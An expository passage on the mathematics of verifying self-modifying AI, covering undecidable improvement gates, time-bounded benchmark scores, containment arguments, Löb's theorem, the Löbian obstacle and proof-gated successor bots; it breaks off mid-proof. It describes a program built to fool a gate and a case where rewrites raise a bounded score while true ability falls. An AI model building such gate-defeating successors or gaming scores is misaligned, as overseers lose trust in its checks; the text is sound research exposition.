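This task is also impossible in general. Suppose the generator proposes q first and p every time after that. Let q run S on p and the generator's code, then return 0 if S picked q and 1 otherwise. Kleene's theorem again supplies the self-reference. If S picks q, then q scores 0 and is no improvement on p. If S does not pick q, then q scores 1 and is an improvement, which S has missed by either answering "none" or returning p.

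Adding randomness to the gate does not help. Suppose a gate flips coins, always stops, and gives the right answer with probability at least 2/3 for every pair of programs. For any pair, there are only finitely many possible sequences of flips. A deterministic program could try them all, calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts, and accept if that probability is at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which cannot exist.

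Hiding the gate's code makes q harder to write, but q still exists. An agent that sees enough of the gate's past decisions may also learn to predict future ones. So secrecy can protect against a particular opponent without making the gate correct.

Moser and colleagues exempt gates that consult a person because their theorems cover only programs. But Fox argues from physics that no machine, however intelligent, can compute a function that a Turing machine cannot. If the same is true of brains, a human reviewer who always gives an answer is also wrong about some programs.

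### What a time limit restores

The result is different if the score itself has a time limit. Let J_T(p) be 1 if p outputs 1 on input 0 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the generator makes at most B proposals and has a limited time to make each one. A searcher can then run every proposal for T steps and return the first that scores higher than p under J_T. It always finishes, returns only improvements, and finds one if the proposals include any.

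The earlier trick fails here because q has to run the searcher to do the opposite. The searcher may spend T steps on each candidate, so its own run takes longer than T steps. A candidate that contains this run cannot finish in time and scores 0. The limits don't have to be constants, as long as the gate can compute them in advance.

Moser and colleagues have formalised the theorems about gates, unbounded search and bounded search in Lean 4, a language whose proofs a machine can check.

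The recovered guarantee covers only the bounded score, and improving that score can make the agent worse. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks. The bounded score counts the tasks a program solves within T steps, and the true score counts every task it would eventually solve. The first program solves all ten, but none within T steps. Each rewrite then speeds up the program on one task enough to get credit but breaks it on another slow task, so the bounded score rises while the true score falls.

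| Rewrites | Solved in time (bounded score) | Solved too late | Never solved | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that judges perfectly by the bounded score accepts all five rewrites, and the agent loses half its abilities. This happens without self-reference or a hostile agent. The Red Queen machine's error bound would not help, because it assumes that measured scores are close to true ones, and here they start ten points apart. The loss matters only if late answers have some value, as they often do for hard problems.

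Moser and colleagues recommend testing occasionally with a longer time limit, which would reveal the lost tasks. They do not establish how quickly the true score can fall if the agent adapts to the schedule of these longer tests.

### Claims that nobody can verify general AI

Some papers draw much stronger conclusions from the same mathematics. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues consider a program that runs an arbitrary program T on an input I and then calls HarmHumans(). This program is harmful exactly when T halts on I, so no procedure can decide for every program whether it is harmful. The construction is the same as in the heater example, where the program runs M and then returns 500.

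"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" assumes that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program on any input, and that its programming language includes at least one harmful operation. The paper concludes that no algorithm can contain such a machine.

The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion does not follow for any particular machine. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research group, made this objection in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). CSER points out that we can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, engineers can often establish what a specific piece of code will do. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that the halting problem does not make every program unpredictable. Their argument therefore assumes that a superintelligence will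 run arbitrary programs, and CSER replies that developers could build one that does not.

Even a machine that runs arbitrary programs may be provably safe in some respect. The heater agent's planner, for example, could simulate any program without getting a setting above 100 past the cap. Simulating arbitrary programs causes trouble only if a simulated program can reach the harmful operation without passing a check. The heater's check is a comparison with 100, but to write a check for a general AI, somebody would have to define harm well enough.

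Alfonseca and colleagues also use a strict definition of "contained", which requires a control procedure to block every harmful program and allow all others. A procedure that blocks every harmful program but also some harmless ones fails this definition. They expect that in practice we will have to accept a small error rate in deciding which machines are harmful, but those errors could all be refusals to run harmless programs.

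Alfonseca and colleagues use *busy beavers* to show how hard even tiny programs can be to analyze. These are the halting Turing machines that write the most symbols for a given number of states. When they wrote, the five-state case was still open, with about 40 machines unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled that case and verified the proof in the Coq proof assistant. The general problem is undecidable, however, and larger machines will need ever more complicated methods.

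Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the pessimistic argument to self-modification. Suppose a fixed rule turns each program into its successor. He shows that, under certain conditions on the rule, keeping the same safety status after the rewrite is a nontrivial behavioural property, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide it for every program. He concludes that we can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and that verifiably safe general AI is therefore not a realistic engineering target.

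The theorem holds, but this conclusion is too strong. Suppose a heater program can return two numbers, its temperature setting and its version number, and is safe if it returns a setting of at most 100. The rewriting rule adds one to the version number, keeps any setting up to 50, and changes any higher setting to 500. A heater set to 60 therefore becomes unsafe after one rewrite. No algorithm can identify all such heaters, because a program may calculate its setting in an arbitrarily complicated way. But a heater that simply returns 20 as its setting is safe after every rewrite, and a one-line induction proves it. Its behaviour still changes with every rewrite, because each version returns a new version number.

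Gumbau Mezquita also argues that any verifier that finishes can inspect only finitely many inputs, so a system could always misbehave on the rest. This is true of a verifier that sees only inputs and outputs, but one that reads source code can cover every input at once, as the four-line proof about cap does. He further claims that only a general AI could audit a general AI, so each supervisor would need its own supervisor, without end. But if the AI has to supply the proof, the auditor can be a small proof checker. He discusses this option and objects mainly to the resources it would require. He also grants that whether a particular system ever falls outside what its verifier can judge is an empirical question.

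Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable ways, based on the theorems of Gödel and Turing. The same objection from particular programs applies. As CSER observes, a person could carry out any program with pencil and paper, but people have reasons for choosing which ones to carry out.

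### Choosing provable programs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had already pointed out in a 2013 paper on self-modifying agents that engineers can choose designs they are able to prove things about, so they do not have to verify arbitrary programs. An agent that builds its own successor can do the same. It has no reason to propose a program like q unless it is trying to defeat the gate.

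*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building systems from a finite set of components that provably have the desired property, combined only by operations that preserve it. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and all of them have the property by construction.

They emphasize halting. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation. If its input has L bits, we could in principle check all 2ᴸ inputs, but a message of 100 eight-bit characters has about 10²⁴¹ possibilities. Their alternative, which requires less computation, is to run a judge program on each output and replace any output it rejects with a harmless default. The heater's cap works this way, with 100 as the default.

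Agents are harder to judge because they run a model in a loop that may never end, so the judge may never receive an output to check. Melo and colleagues suggest forcing the system into a final state after a limited time, using a step counter or a mechanism inside the model. They stress that this makes alignment decidable but does not make the system aligned.

In fact, halting alone does not even make it decidable. Consider this heater:

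```
heater(x):
    run M on w for at most x steps
    if M has stopped: return 500
    else: return 20
```

The heater program halts on every input x, but it stays below 100 for all x only if M never stops, so deciding whether such heaters are safe would again solve the halting problem. If M searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic (PA), we get a single program that is safe if PA is consistent, but in that case PA cannot prove it safe. To avoid this, a designer must limit the inputs as well as the running time, or check each output as it appears.

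### What the choice costs

Every such restriction rules out some useful behaviour. A step limit cuts off long calculations, and default outputs make a system less accurate. Gumbau Mezquita adds that an agent that plans only a few steps ahead cannot account for long-term consequences, and that an agent is unavailable during the required check after each rewrite.

We can describe part of the loss exactly. Suppose a language allows only programs that halt on every input, and a machine can recognise which texts belong to it. List its one-input programs as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, and define

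g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1.

We can always compute g(n) by finding the nth program, running it on n and adding one. But g differs from each program fₙ on the list at input n, so the language cannot express g, even though g always halts. The language cannot express its own interpreter either, because g would be easy to write with one.

An agent confined to such a language therefore cannot contain a simulator that works for every successor written in the same language. It can contain a simulator that stops after, say, a trillion steps, which would be enough for most purposes.

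It is harder to say whether restricting advanced AI to provably safe programs is acceptable. Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss restricted programs because they expect that solving problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change will require machines without such limits. They do not show that any of these problems requires a program whose safety cannot be proved, but nobody has shown that provably safe programs are enough either, and the Darwin Gödel Machine made its gains without proving anything.

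## Why can an agent not prove that its own reasoning is sound?

Choosing only provable programs avoids the problem posed by Rice's theorem, but it is still hard to approve a natural kind of successor, one that will itself act on proofs. Such a successor is safe only if what it proves is true. A parent that reasons from the same axioms would therefore have to prove that whatever those axioms prove is true. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove this about itself. It is also why Payor's bot could not accept a copy of itself and why the agent with two bills took the five.

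### Löb's theorem, line by line

Let T be a formal system that contains PA, so that the three derivability conditions hold for it, and let □ stand for provability in T. *Löb's theorem* is:

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

So T can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it can prove φ anyway. The entry *Löb's theorem* in nLab, a mathematics wiki, gives a version closer to how people use it. To show that a statement is provable, it is enough to prove the statement assuming that it is provable.

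Löb's proof resembles an old paradox in ordinary language. Take the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", and suppose it is true. Then its "if" part is also true, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists, which is what the sentence says. The sentence is therefore true, and Santa Claus exists. Arithmetic avoids this paradox because it cannot define truth for its own sentences. But it can define provability, and Löb's proof uses "provable" where the paradox uses "true".

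By quining, there is a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ (□L → φ). Roughly, L is "if I am provable, then φ". T can then derive each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → φ). This is half of the definition of L.
2. □L → □(□L → φ). T has proved that L implies something, so it can also prove that if L is provable, that something is provable (conditions 1 and 2).
3. □L → (□□L → □φ). Condition 2 splits the provable "if" sentence at the end of line 2 into its two parts.
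4. □L → □□L. This is condition 3: if L has a proof, then it is provable that L has a proof.
5. □L → □φ. Lines 3 and 4 together show that a proof of L would give a proof of φ.
6. □φ → φ. This is the assumption of the theorem, and the proof uses it only here.
7. □L → φ. This follows from lines 5 and 6.
8. L. Line 7 is exactly what L is equivalent to.
9. □L. T has just proved L, so by condition 1 it can prove that L is provable.
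10. φ. This follows from lines 7 and 9.

The first five lines hold for any φ, including false ones. For example, T can refute "cap(7) = 500" in a few steps, because cap(7) is 7. Yet if T is consistent, it cannot prove "if cap(7) = 500 is provable, then cap(7) = 500", because by the theorem it would then also prove that cap(7) = 500. So the difficulty arises even when φ is easy to settle.

### When φ is a contradiction

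The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The claim that T is consistent is ¬□⊥, "there is no proof of ⊥". Denying a sentence is the same as claiming that it implies a contradiction, so ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. If T proves □⊥ → ⊥, then by Löb's theorem T proves ⊥. So a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency. This is *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem*, which Gödel published in 1931.

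We can also derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and let U be T with ¬φ as an extra axiom. Then U proves ¬□φ, the claim that T has no proof of φ. But a contradiction in U would give a proof of φ in T, so U in effect proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, U must be inconsistent, so T proves φ.

Even if an agent could prove in its own formal system, T, that T is consistent, the proof would be poor evidence, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including the one stating its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem causes more trouble when the agent reasons about another program with the same axioms, where a proof of consistency would be useful.

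Both theorems apply only to systems with enough arithmetic for the derivability conditions to hold. The logician Dan Willard has built weaker systems that prove their own consistency, but they cannot prove that every pair of numbers has a product.

### The step that fails between parent and child

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applies this to agents that build other agents. An agent *tiles* if it will approve successors built on the same pattern, which approve further ones, and so on, like tiles covering a floor.

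A parent agent A has a goal G. For any action b, let Safe(b) be the sentence "if b is performed, then G is achieved or nothing important changes". The parent performs b only after finding a proof of Safe(b) in T. One action open to the parent is to build a child B with the same rule, goal and axioms, but perhaps a faster processor.

A can read B's code. It sees that B's motors move only when a proof checker has accepted something, so it can prove in T:

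(1) For every action b, if B performs b, then □Safe(b).

It can also check that nothing important changes if B never acts. But to show that building B is safe, A has to prove:

(2) For every action b, if B performs b, then Safe(b).

The two statements differ by a single box. The natural way to remove it is to prove □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for every action b that B might perform. By Löb's theorem, a consistent T proves this only for actions it can already prove safe. This excludes unsafe actions and actions whose safety T cannot settle, and A does not know in advance which ones these are. So A finds no proof of (2) and does not build B. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the *Löbian obstacle*.

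In the simplest case, B considers one action b and performs it exactly when T proves Safe(b). Then (2) reduces to □Safe(b) → Safe(b). Adding the ten lines above to any proof of this formula gives a proof of Safe(b). A would therefore have to prove Safe(b) itself before it could approve B, so there would be no point in delegating.

As with Payor's bot, people reasoning outside T can see that B is safe if T is sound, but A's rule allows only proofs in T.

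The proof-gated agent described earlier also had a limit L on the length of proofs. With a fixed limit, T can prove each instance of the missing step by going through every text of at most L characters. That proof is far longer than L, however, so a parent with the same limit would not find it. (A version of Löb's theorem also exists for proofs of bounded length.)

A similar gap appears in pure arithmetic. Let ψ(n) be "the number n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". If T is consistent, it can prove ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on, by checking each number. T can also prove that all of these sentences are provable. If n does not code such a proof, checking n confirms it, and if n does, T proves everything, including ψ(n). But T cannot prove "for every n, ψ(n)", because that is the claim that T is consistent.

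Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want agents to avoid this position. Bak (2015) quotes their list of requirements in *Strongly-normalising agents*. One is that an agent that believes every case of a claim is provable should be able to believe the claim. Another is that if a machine in the next room is identical to A's own proof searcher, its result should count for as much as A's. Under the rule above, it counts for less. If A's own searcher proves Safe(b), A performs b. If A learns only that the other machine has proved Safe(b), A has □Safe(b) and must find or see the proof before it can act.

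### Trusting choices that nobody can foresee

A would not need the missing step if it could work out every action B would take and prove each one safe, but the Vingean principle rules this out for any child worth building. Yudkowsky turns the principle into a rule that the parent's reasoning may refer to the child's actions only inside quantifiers. A may prove things about "every action that B performs", as in (1) and (2), but it may not rely on knowing that B will perform a particular action.

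This kind of reasoning often works, as it did for the heater agent's cap. Similarly, someone can read a chess program's code and prove that all its moves will be legal, without knowing what they will be, because the program checks each move against the rules before playing it.

Agent B cannot directly test whether an action will achieve a goal, so it checks for a proof instead. Agent A knows that every action B takes has passed this check. A must then infer "this is safe" from "B has a proof that this is safe", and Löb's theorem blocks that inference.

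A could instead check each proof that B produces. Once A has checked a proof of Safe(b), it can conclude Safe(b) itself and does not need the missing step. This is a reasonable way to use a powerful prover, but A must keep running as B's supervisor, so B can never replace it.

The problem grows with the length of the chain of agents. To trust the millionth agent, the designers of the first would have to argue that the millionth is safe because the agent before it builds only safe agents, which is true because the agent before that one builds only safe agents, and so on. The first agent needs the same argument. If each agent judges the next by proof, every step of the argument infers that an agent is safe from the fact that it is provably safe.

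### Giving the parent a stronger theory

If A lacks a step, we might add it as an axiom, but it matters which system the axiom is about. Suppose we use quining to add the axiom "whatever this system proves, including with the help of this axiom, is true". The new system then proves □φ → φ for every φ, where □φ means that the new system itself proves φ. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves every φ, so it is inconsistent.

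The safe choice is to add axioms about the old system only. Let T+1 be T plus the axiom "for every n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n)" for each property φ. If T is sound, these axioms are true, so T+1 is also sound. If the child reasons in T, a parent that reasons in T+1 can remove the box from (1) and so approve the child.

The child has only T, however, so it cannot approve a child of its own that uses T. For the grandchild to use T as well, the first agent must start with T+2, which adds the same kind of axioms about T+1. An agent that starts with T+3 can build one that uses T+2, which can build one that uses T+1, which can build one that uses T. That last agent can approve only successors that reason in something weaker than T.

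Adding infinitely many axioms does not remove the limit. Let T+ω be the system that has all the axioms of T+1, T+2, T+3 and so on. For each number n, T+ω proves that T+n is sound, but it does not prove that *all* of these systems are sound. Any proof in T+ω uses finitely many axioms and so belongs to some T+n, which means that proving them all sound would also prove T+ω itself sound, which it cannot do. So an agent that uses T+ω can give its child T+5 or T+1,000,000, but it has to choose a number, and each later agent in the chain must use a system with a lower number than its parent's.

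We can go further, to T+ω+1, which adds axioms about T+ω, and then to T+ω+2, and eventually to T+ω·2. The labels are *ordinals*, which extend the counting numbers beyond infinity. However large the ordinals are, any strictly decreasing sequence of them ends after finitely many steps. Suppose we start at ω·2+3:

- Three successors take the chain down to ω·2.
- The next has to be less than ω·2, say ω+1,000. Another 1,000 successors reach ω.
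- The next has to be finite, say 1,000,000. A million more reach 0.

That makes 1,001,005 successors. A different choice of numbers would give a longer chain, but no choice gives an endless one.

The length of the chain is not a serious limit in practice, because an agent that uses T+ω could choose T+10¹⁰⁰ for its child, and no real chain of rewrites would be that long. The stronger objection is that each agent must reason in a weaker system than its parent, even though self-improvement is meant to make agents more capable.

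The hydra game shows what a child can lose. A hydra is a tree whose tips are heads. Each turn the player cuts off a head, and the hydra usually grows several copies of the part of the tree just below the cut. The number of heads may rise enormously at first, but the player always wins, whatever the order of the cuts. PA+1 can prove this for hydras of all heights at once, but PA can prove it only for each fixed height separately. So a parent that uses PA+1 might approve a procedure that plays the game until the hydra is dead, while its child, which uses PA, might be unable to prove that the procedure always finishes. Ordinary software verification rarely comes near such limits. Still, an agent that has to give its successor weaker mathematics does not tile in the sense that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted. They and others have since found constructions in which the system does not get weaker,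 though each has drawbacks.

### Does the obstacle matter?

Nobody in this debate disputes the theorem, and the researchers who raised it as an obstacle for AI never claimed that it would stop anyone from building AI. In his post announcing the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky described its content as very far from how a realistic AI would work. He added in the comments that anyone able to build a "Friendly AI", one that reliably keeps good goals, would by default not have been troubled by the obstacle, and might solve it while working on something else. He still thought it was worth studying, because it turns a vague worry about stable self-modification into a problem where researchers can tell whether a proposed solution works.

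He compared it to chess. A method that needs unlimited computing power to play perfectly will not beat Kasparov, but someone who cannot even describe such a method does not understand the game well enough to build Deep Blue. MIRI held a similar view in 2015. It thought that real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but that proofs were the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

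One commenter on the announcement objected that advanced AI could be designed in so many ways that work on any one model would probably be irrelevant. The commenter argued that one could just as well model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own scoring rules. Yudkowsky replied that he would also be interested in a paper on an economy that builds another economy while preserving certain prices, because people can say exactly what any precise model leaves out.

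This is a fair defence of starting somewhere, but the chess comparison depends on a similarity between ideal and real agents that is still in question. Deep Blue searched a tree of possible games, as the ideal player would, so understanding the ideal helped with the real machine. If advanced AI does not decide by proof, the ideal proof-based agent may be a poor guide to it. Yudkowsky himself wrote that he could not be certain the analogy holds.

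### Can trust lie outside the logic?

Morgan Rogers (2021), in *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, argues that the problem comes from expecting logic to establish its own soundness, which it cannot do. The symbols of a formal system mean nothing until someone connects them to things in the world, and whether the system is sound depends on that connection. For example, an agent that plays chess without knowing about castling will draw false conclusions by valid steps. So no agent can justify its reasoning from within. People can't either, but they reason anyway because they believe the conclusions of their logic tend to be true.

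On this view, an agent too can believe that proofs in T have true conclusions, test that belief against experience, and revise it when it fails. The belief covers proofs from any source, so if A expects its own proofs in T to have true conclusions, it should expect the same of B's. Rogers concludes that this removes the obstacle.

Abram Demski, who also works on agents that trust their successors, raised several objections in the discussion that followed. If the extra belief is "T is sound", A is in effect using T+1, so it can trust agents that use T but not agents that, like A itself, also hold the extra belief. If the belief is "T together with this belief is sound", adding it to the logic makes the logic inconsistent. Rogers answered that the belief should stay out of the logic, and that B's beliefs do not matter as long as B produces valid proofs in T.

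Demski saw two ways to read this proposal. If only B is restricted to proofs in T, then B is weaker than its parent, as in the hierarchy. If A is restricted too, then A cannot prove that handing a task to B is safe.

They also disagreed about what "trust" means. Rogers holds that a definition of trust is faulty if an agent can fail to trust itself. Demski defines trusting someone as being willing to rely on them for critical tasks. Simple logical agents fail to trust themselves in this sense, and he considers this a defect in the agents, not in the definition. He repeatedly asked for the design of an agent that would use the outside belief to make a decision.

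Demski's argument is the stronger one. Rogers is right that trust in a set of axioms has to begin outside them. We trust the proof-gated agent because we assume that T is sound, which we have not proved in T. But A acts only on proofs, so a belief that is never used in a proof cannot change what A does. For such a belief to matter, someone would have to change the rule for acting. For example, the designers could let A approve, without further proof, every successor that acts only through an exact copy of A's gate. If T is sound, this is safe, but A can then never improve its gate. Demski accepts as legitimate the more radical response of no longer basing an agent's decisions on logic. That leaves open how an agent built on something else would justify relying on its own future judgement.

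Bak sketches a stricter alternative, in which an agent counts a statement as known only if it holds a proof of it. The proof is written as a program in a language where every program halts, so the agent can always check it. When an agent learns that another agent holds a proof, it can copy that proof into its successor's store of knowledge. No agent needs to assume that every provable statement is true. This works well for sharing results, but it does not help an agent that has to approve its successor now, based on proofs the successor will find later.

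### Can verification do without self-trust?

Sceptics who have verified programs have a more practical objection. Engineers routinely prove facts about complicated software, and they never seem to need a theorem about the soundness of their own axioms. A common method divides a program's possible states into finitely many regions. It draws an arrow from one region to another if any state in the first could lead to any state in the second, then checks that no path of arrows reaches a bad region. Some arrows may represent steps the real program never takes, so the method rejects some safe programs, but it never accepts an unsafe one. An agent that chooses its own rewrites could choose ones that pass this check.

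Some rewrites are even easier to verify. If an agent replaces a slow sorting routine with a fast one, it can prove that both give the same output on every input. The rewrite is then as safe as the original, except for any effects of timing, and the agent does not have to prove that the original was safe.

The logician Benja Fallenstein expects that a self-improving AI would need something very like formal proof to be confident enough in most of its rewrites (interviewed in Muehlhauser, 2013, *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*). Fallenstein asks sceptics to imagine a careful person whose mind runs on a computer and who tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes to their own code, while keeping the same values. Fallenstein thinks that with ordinary human judgement, this person would either end up with different values or stop long before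 the billionth change because they could not be sure enough of each one. The engineers' methods would not be enough either, because they analyse code that already exists. The first agent in a long chain has to know that its successor will reason correctly about programs that nobody has written yet.

The thought experiment gives a good reason not to rely on ordinary judgement, but it does not show that the agent must trust its own proofs in general. Suppose the heater agent may install a new version only if that version passes a fixed test that compares text. The new version must end with the two lines of the cap and contain an exact copy of the test. Its planner must be written in a restricted language that cannot alter the cap or the test, or install anything without running the test. PA can then prove, by induction along the chain of versions, that no version ever returns a setting above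 100. The proof never uses □φ → φ, because the test checks for certain features of the code, and PA can prove directly that code with those features is safe. The proof holds however long the chain is, even if the planners become far cleverer than anyone who wrote the test.

A fixed test recognises only designs that its writers anticipated. A proof gate accepts any design for which somebody finds a proof, and this flexibility makes its soundness hard to prove. How much this obstacle matters therefore depends on how much a fixed test can cover. A fixed test is enough to enforce a limit on a heater's setting. For a goal like avoiding harm to people, nobody has written a test that recognises the safe designs, and an agent that had to prove each new design safe would run into Löb's theorem as soon as it considered a successor that works in the same way.

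## Which proof methods let an agent approve a successor like itself?

A proof gate that could approve a copy of itself would last as long as the heater's fixed test, and it would also approve designs nobody had foreseen. Löb's theorem rules out the direct method, in which the parent proves that everything its child will ever prove is true. Researchers have found several indirect methods, and the chocolate problem that Payor's bot failed is small enough to use for comparing them.

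The problem comes from cousin_it's LessWrong post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*. A bot should be *good* in Payor's sense, so that every chain of successors keeps taking the chocolate, and should accept as wide a range of successors as it safely can.

Two simple bots are good but of little use. One takes the chocolate and refuses every successor, so it can never improve. The other accepts Y only if Y's source code is identical to its own, which it can check by quining. This bot is easy to prove good because all its chains consist of identical bots, but it would refuse a copy of itself with one variable renamed.

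Payor's first bot, the naive proof-gated bot N, takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T proves good(Y). To approve its own copy, N would need a proof of □good(Y) → good(Y) for every Y, including a bot R that always refuses chocolate. T can prove that R is not good, so from the implication for R it would also prove that good(R) has no proof. That amounts to proving its own consistency, which no consistent T can do. If T is sound, N would never accept R, but T cannot prove this, so N refuses its copy.

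### Asking for a proof at every link

In *working through a small tiling result*, Payor traces the trouble to the demand for a single proof, available now, that all future proofs of any length are trustworthy. He asks for something weaker, a proof that whenever a successor turns up later, there will be a proof about that successor. His new notion, written here as good*, is:

good*(X) ↔ X takes the chocolate, and □good*(Y) for every Y that X accepts.

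The definition mentions itself only inside the box, where it is a piece of text, so quining makes it legitimate. Let P be a bot that takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when □good*(Y). Putting P into the definition gives:

good*(P) ↔ P takes the chocolate, and □good*(Y) → □good*(Y) for every Y.

The last part is "if A, then A". T can prove this without assuming its own soundness, so T proves good*(P), and P accepts its copy.

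T still cannot prove that P is good in the original sense, but we can prove it from outside T if we assume that T is sound. Suppose P accepts X₁, X₁ accepts X₂, and so on. Since P accepted X₁, T proves good*(X₁), and so good*(X₁) is true. Therefore X₁ takes the chocolate, and T proves good*(X₂), which is also true. The argument continues down the chain, using the soundness of T once at each link. The naive bot had to make this argument inside T. We already had to assume that T is sound in order to trust any proof-gated agent, so the repair adds no new assumption.

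P also accepts every bot that N accepts, as long as T can confirm each acceptance by rerunning the search that led to it. The proof uses Löb's theorem to show that provably good bots are also provably good*. Suppose this claim is provable, and take a provably good bot Y that accepts some Z. Then Z is provably good too, so by the claim it is provably good*, which is all that good*(Y) requires. The claim therefore follows from its own provability, and by Löb's theorem T proves it. So P accepts N, although N will not accept a copy of itself.

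A commenter on Payor's post objected that an equation like the one for good* usually has many solutions, so P might distrust a bot that used a different one, but then withdrew the objection. Two solutions could differ only inside the box, so if T proves them equivalent, they are equivalent. By Löb's theorem again, T proves them equivalent.

### Successors that Payor's bot still refuses

In Payor's example, D accepts Y when T proves *that T proves* good*(Y). D might consult a proof server that reports only that a proof exists. If T is sound, D is as safe as P, but to accept D, P needs a proof in T that □□good*(Y) → □good*(Y) for every Y. When Y is the chocolate-refusing R, this amounts to □□⊥ → □⊥. By Löb's theorem, T proves that only if it proves □⊥, which states that T is inconsistent, and a sound T does not prove □⊥.

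P also refuses a successor that follows the same rule but reasons in the stronger system T+1. To accept it, P would need a proof in T that T+1 is consistent if T is. Since T+1 contains T and proves T consistent, T+1 would then prove its own consistency. So P can replace its planner or hardware but can't strengthen its axioms. Most software improvements need no new axioms, so this restriction may be tolerable.

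Suppose we accept Y if ψ(Y), where ψ(Y) means "Y is good*, or ψ(Y) is provable". This rule allows any amount of nesting, so it lets D in, but it also lets in every other bot, including R. The implication □ψ(Y) → ψ(Y) holds by definition, so by Löb's theorem T proves ψ(Y) for every bot. Payor expects more flexible nesting to cause difficulties. He calls his repair brittle and specific to the problem, since it depends on adding a layer of proof just before the successor runs its own proof search. He credits the idea to a LessWrong comment from 13 years earlier.

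### Not losing sooner than the parent

cousin_it compares the successor with its parent. The obvious rule is for a bot X to accept Y if PA proves "if X is good, then Y is good". X certainly accepts itself under this rule, but unfortunately it accepts everything else too. Let A be the sentence "X accepts Y". PA proves each of these lines:

1. A → (good(X) → good(Y)), because a good bot accepts only good bots.
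2. □A → □(good(X) → good(Y)), from line 1.
3. □A → A, because the second half of line 2 is exactly X's condition for accepting Y.
4. A, by Löb's theorem.

The rule that works is based on how many steps it takes a bot to lose. A bot loses in one step if it refuses the chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a bot that refuses the chocolate, and so on. X takes the chocolate, and accepts Y if PA proves that, for every n, Y cannot lose within n steps if X cannot.

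X again accepts itself, as well as any bot that PA proves good. If PA is sound, X is also good. X cannot lose in one step, so no bot it accepts can lose in one step either. X therefore cannot lose within two steps, so neither can any bot it accepts, and so on for every number of steps. A gap of one step prevents the four-line disaster. If X accepts Y and X is safe for n steps, it follows only that Y is safe for n − 1 steps, but the rule requires n.

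A correspondent named Wei suggested to cousin_it a variant in which X accepts Y if PA proves that Y takes the chocolate and accepts only programs that X would accept. This bot also accepts itself, but it accepts no successor more permissive than itself. cousin_it found a program that passes the step-counting rule and fails Wei's. Like Payor's bot, the step-counting bot rejects a successor that applies the same rule with the axioms of T+1.

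### Chains of theories that never end

Earlier constructions let the theory change from parent to child. In the sequence T, T+1, T+2 and so on, an agent can trust only theories that come before its own, so every chain of successors eventually reaches T and ends. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoided this in 2013 by defining each theory in terms of the *next* one, so that an agent using T₀ can trust T₁, an agent using T₁ can trust T₂, and the chain never ends. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits this seemingly circular definition.

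The simplest version is inconsistent. For each n, let Tₙ be PA plus "whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true". Any proof in T₀ becomes a proof in T₁ if we raise every index in it by one. T₀ can prove this, and it has the axiom that whatever T₁ proves is true, so it proves that whatever T₀ proves is true. By Löb's theorem, T₀ is therefore inconsistent.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore added a condition to the axiom. Let ψ(n) now be "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory", and let Tₙ be PA plus "if ψ(n), then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true". PA can prove ψ(n) for each particular n, so Tₙ can prove that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. But PA cannot prove ψ(n) for all n at once, so the step that raises every index fails. If set theory is consistent, so are all these theories.

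These theories are not sound, however. T₀ derives a contradiction from the assumption that ψ(n) holds for every n. It therefore proves that ψ(n) fails for some n, which amounts to proving that set theory is inconsistent. An agent with these axioms would start with a false belief about mathematics. The logician Albert Visser also constructed a chain of consistent but unsound theories in which each fully trusts the next, and *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) rebuilds it with a guard much like ψ.

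Fallenstein and Paul Christiano found a sound chain at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. As described by Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, Tₙ is PA plus "if ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent". Here is why T₀ is consistent:

1. Suppose set theory is inconsistent, and let n be the first number that codes a contradiction in it. Then the extra axiom of Tₙ does nothing, so Tₙ is just PA. Tₙ₋₁ is PA plus "PA is consistent", Tₙ₋₂ adds another layer, and T₀ is a finite tower of such layers.
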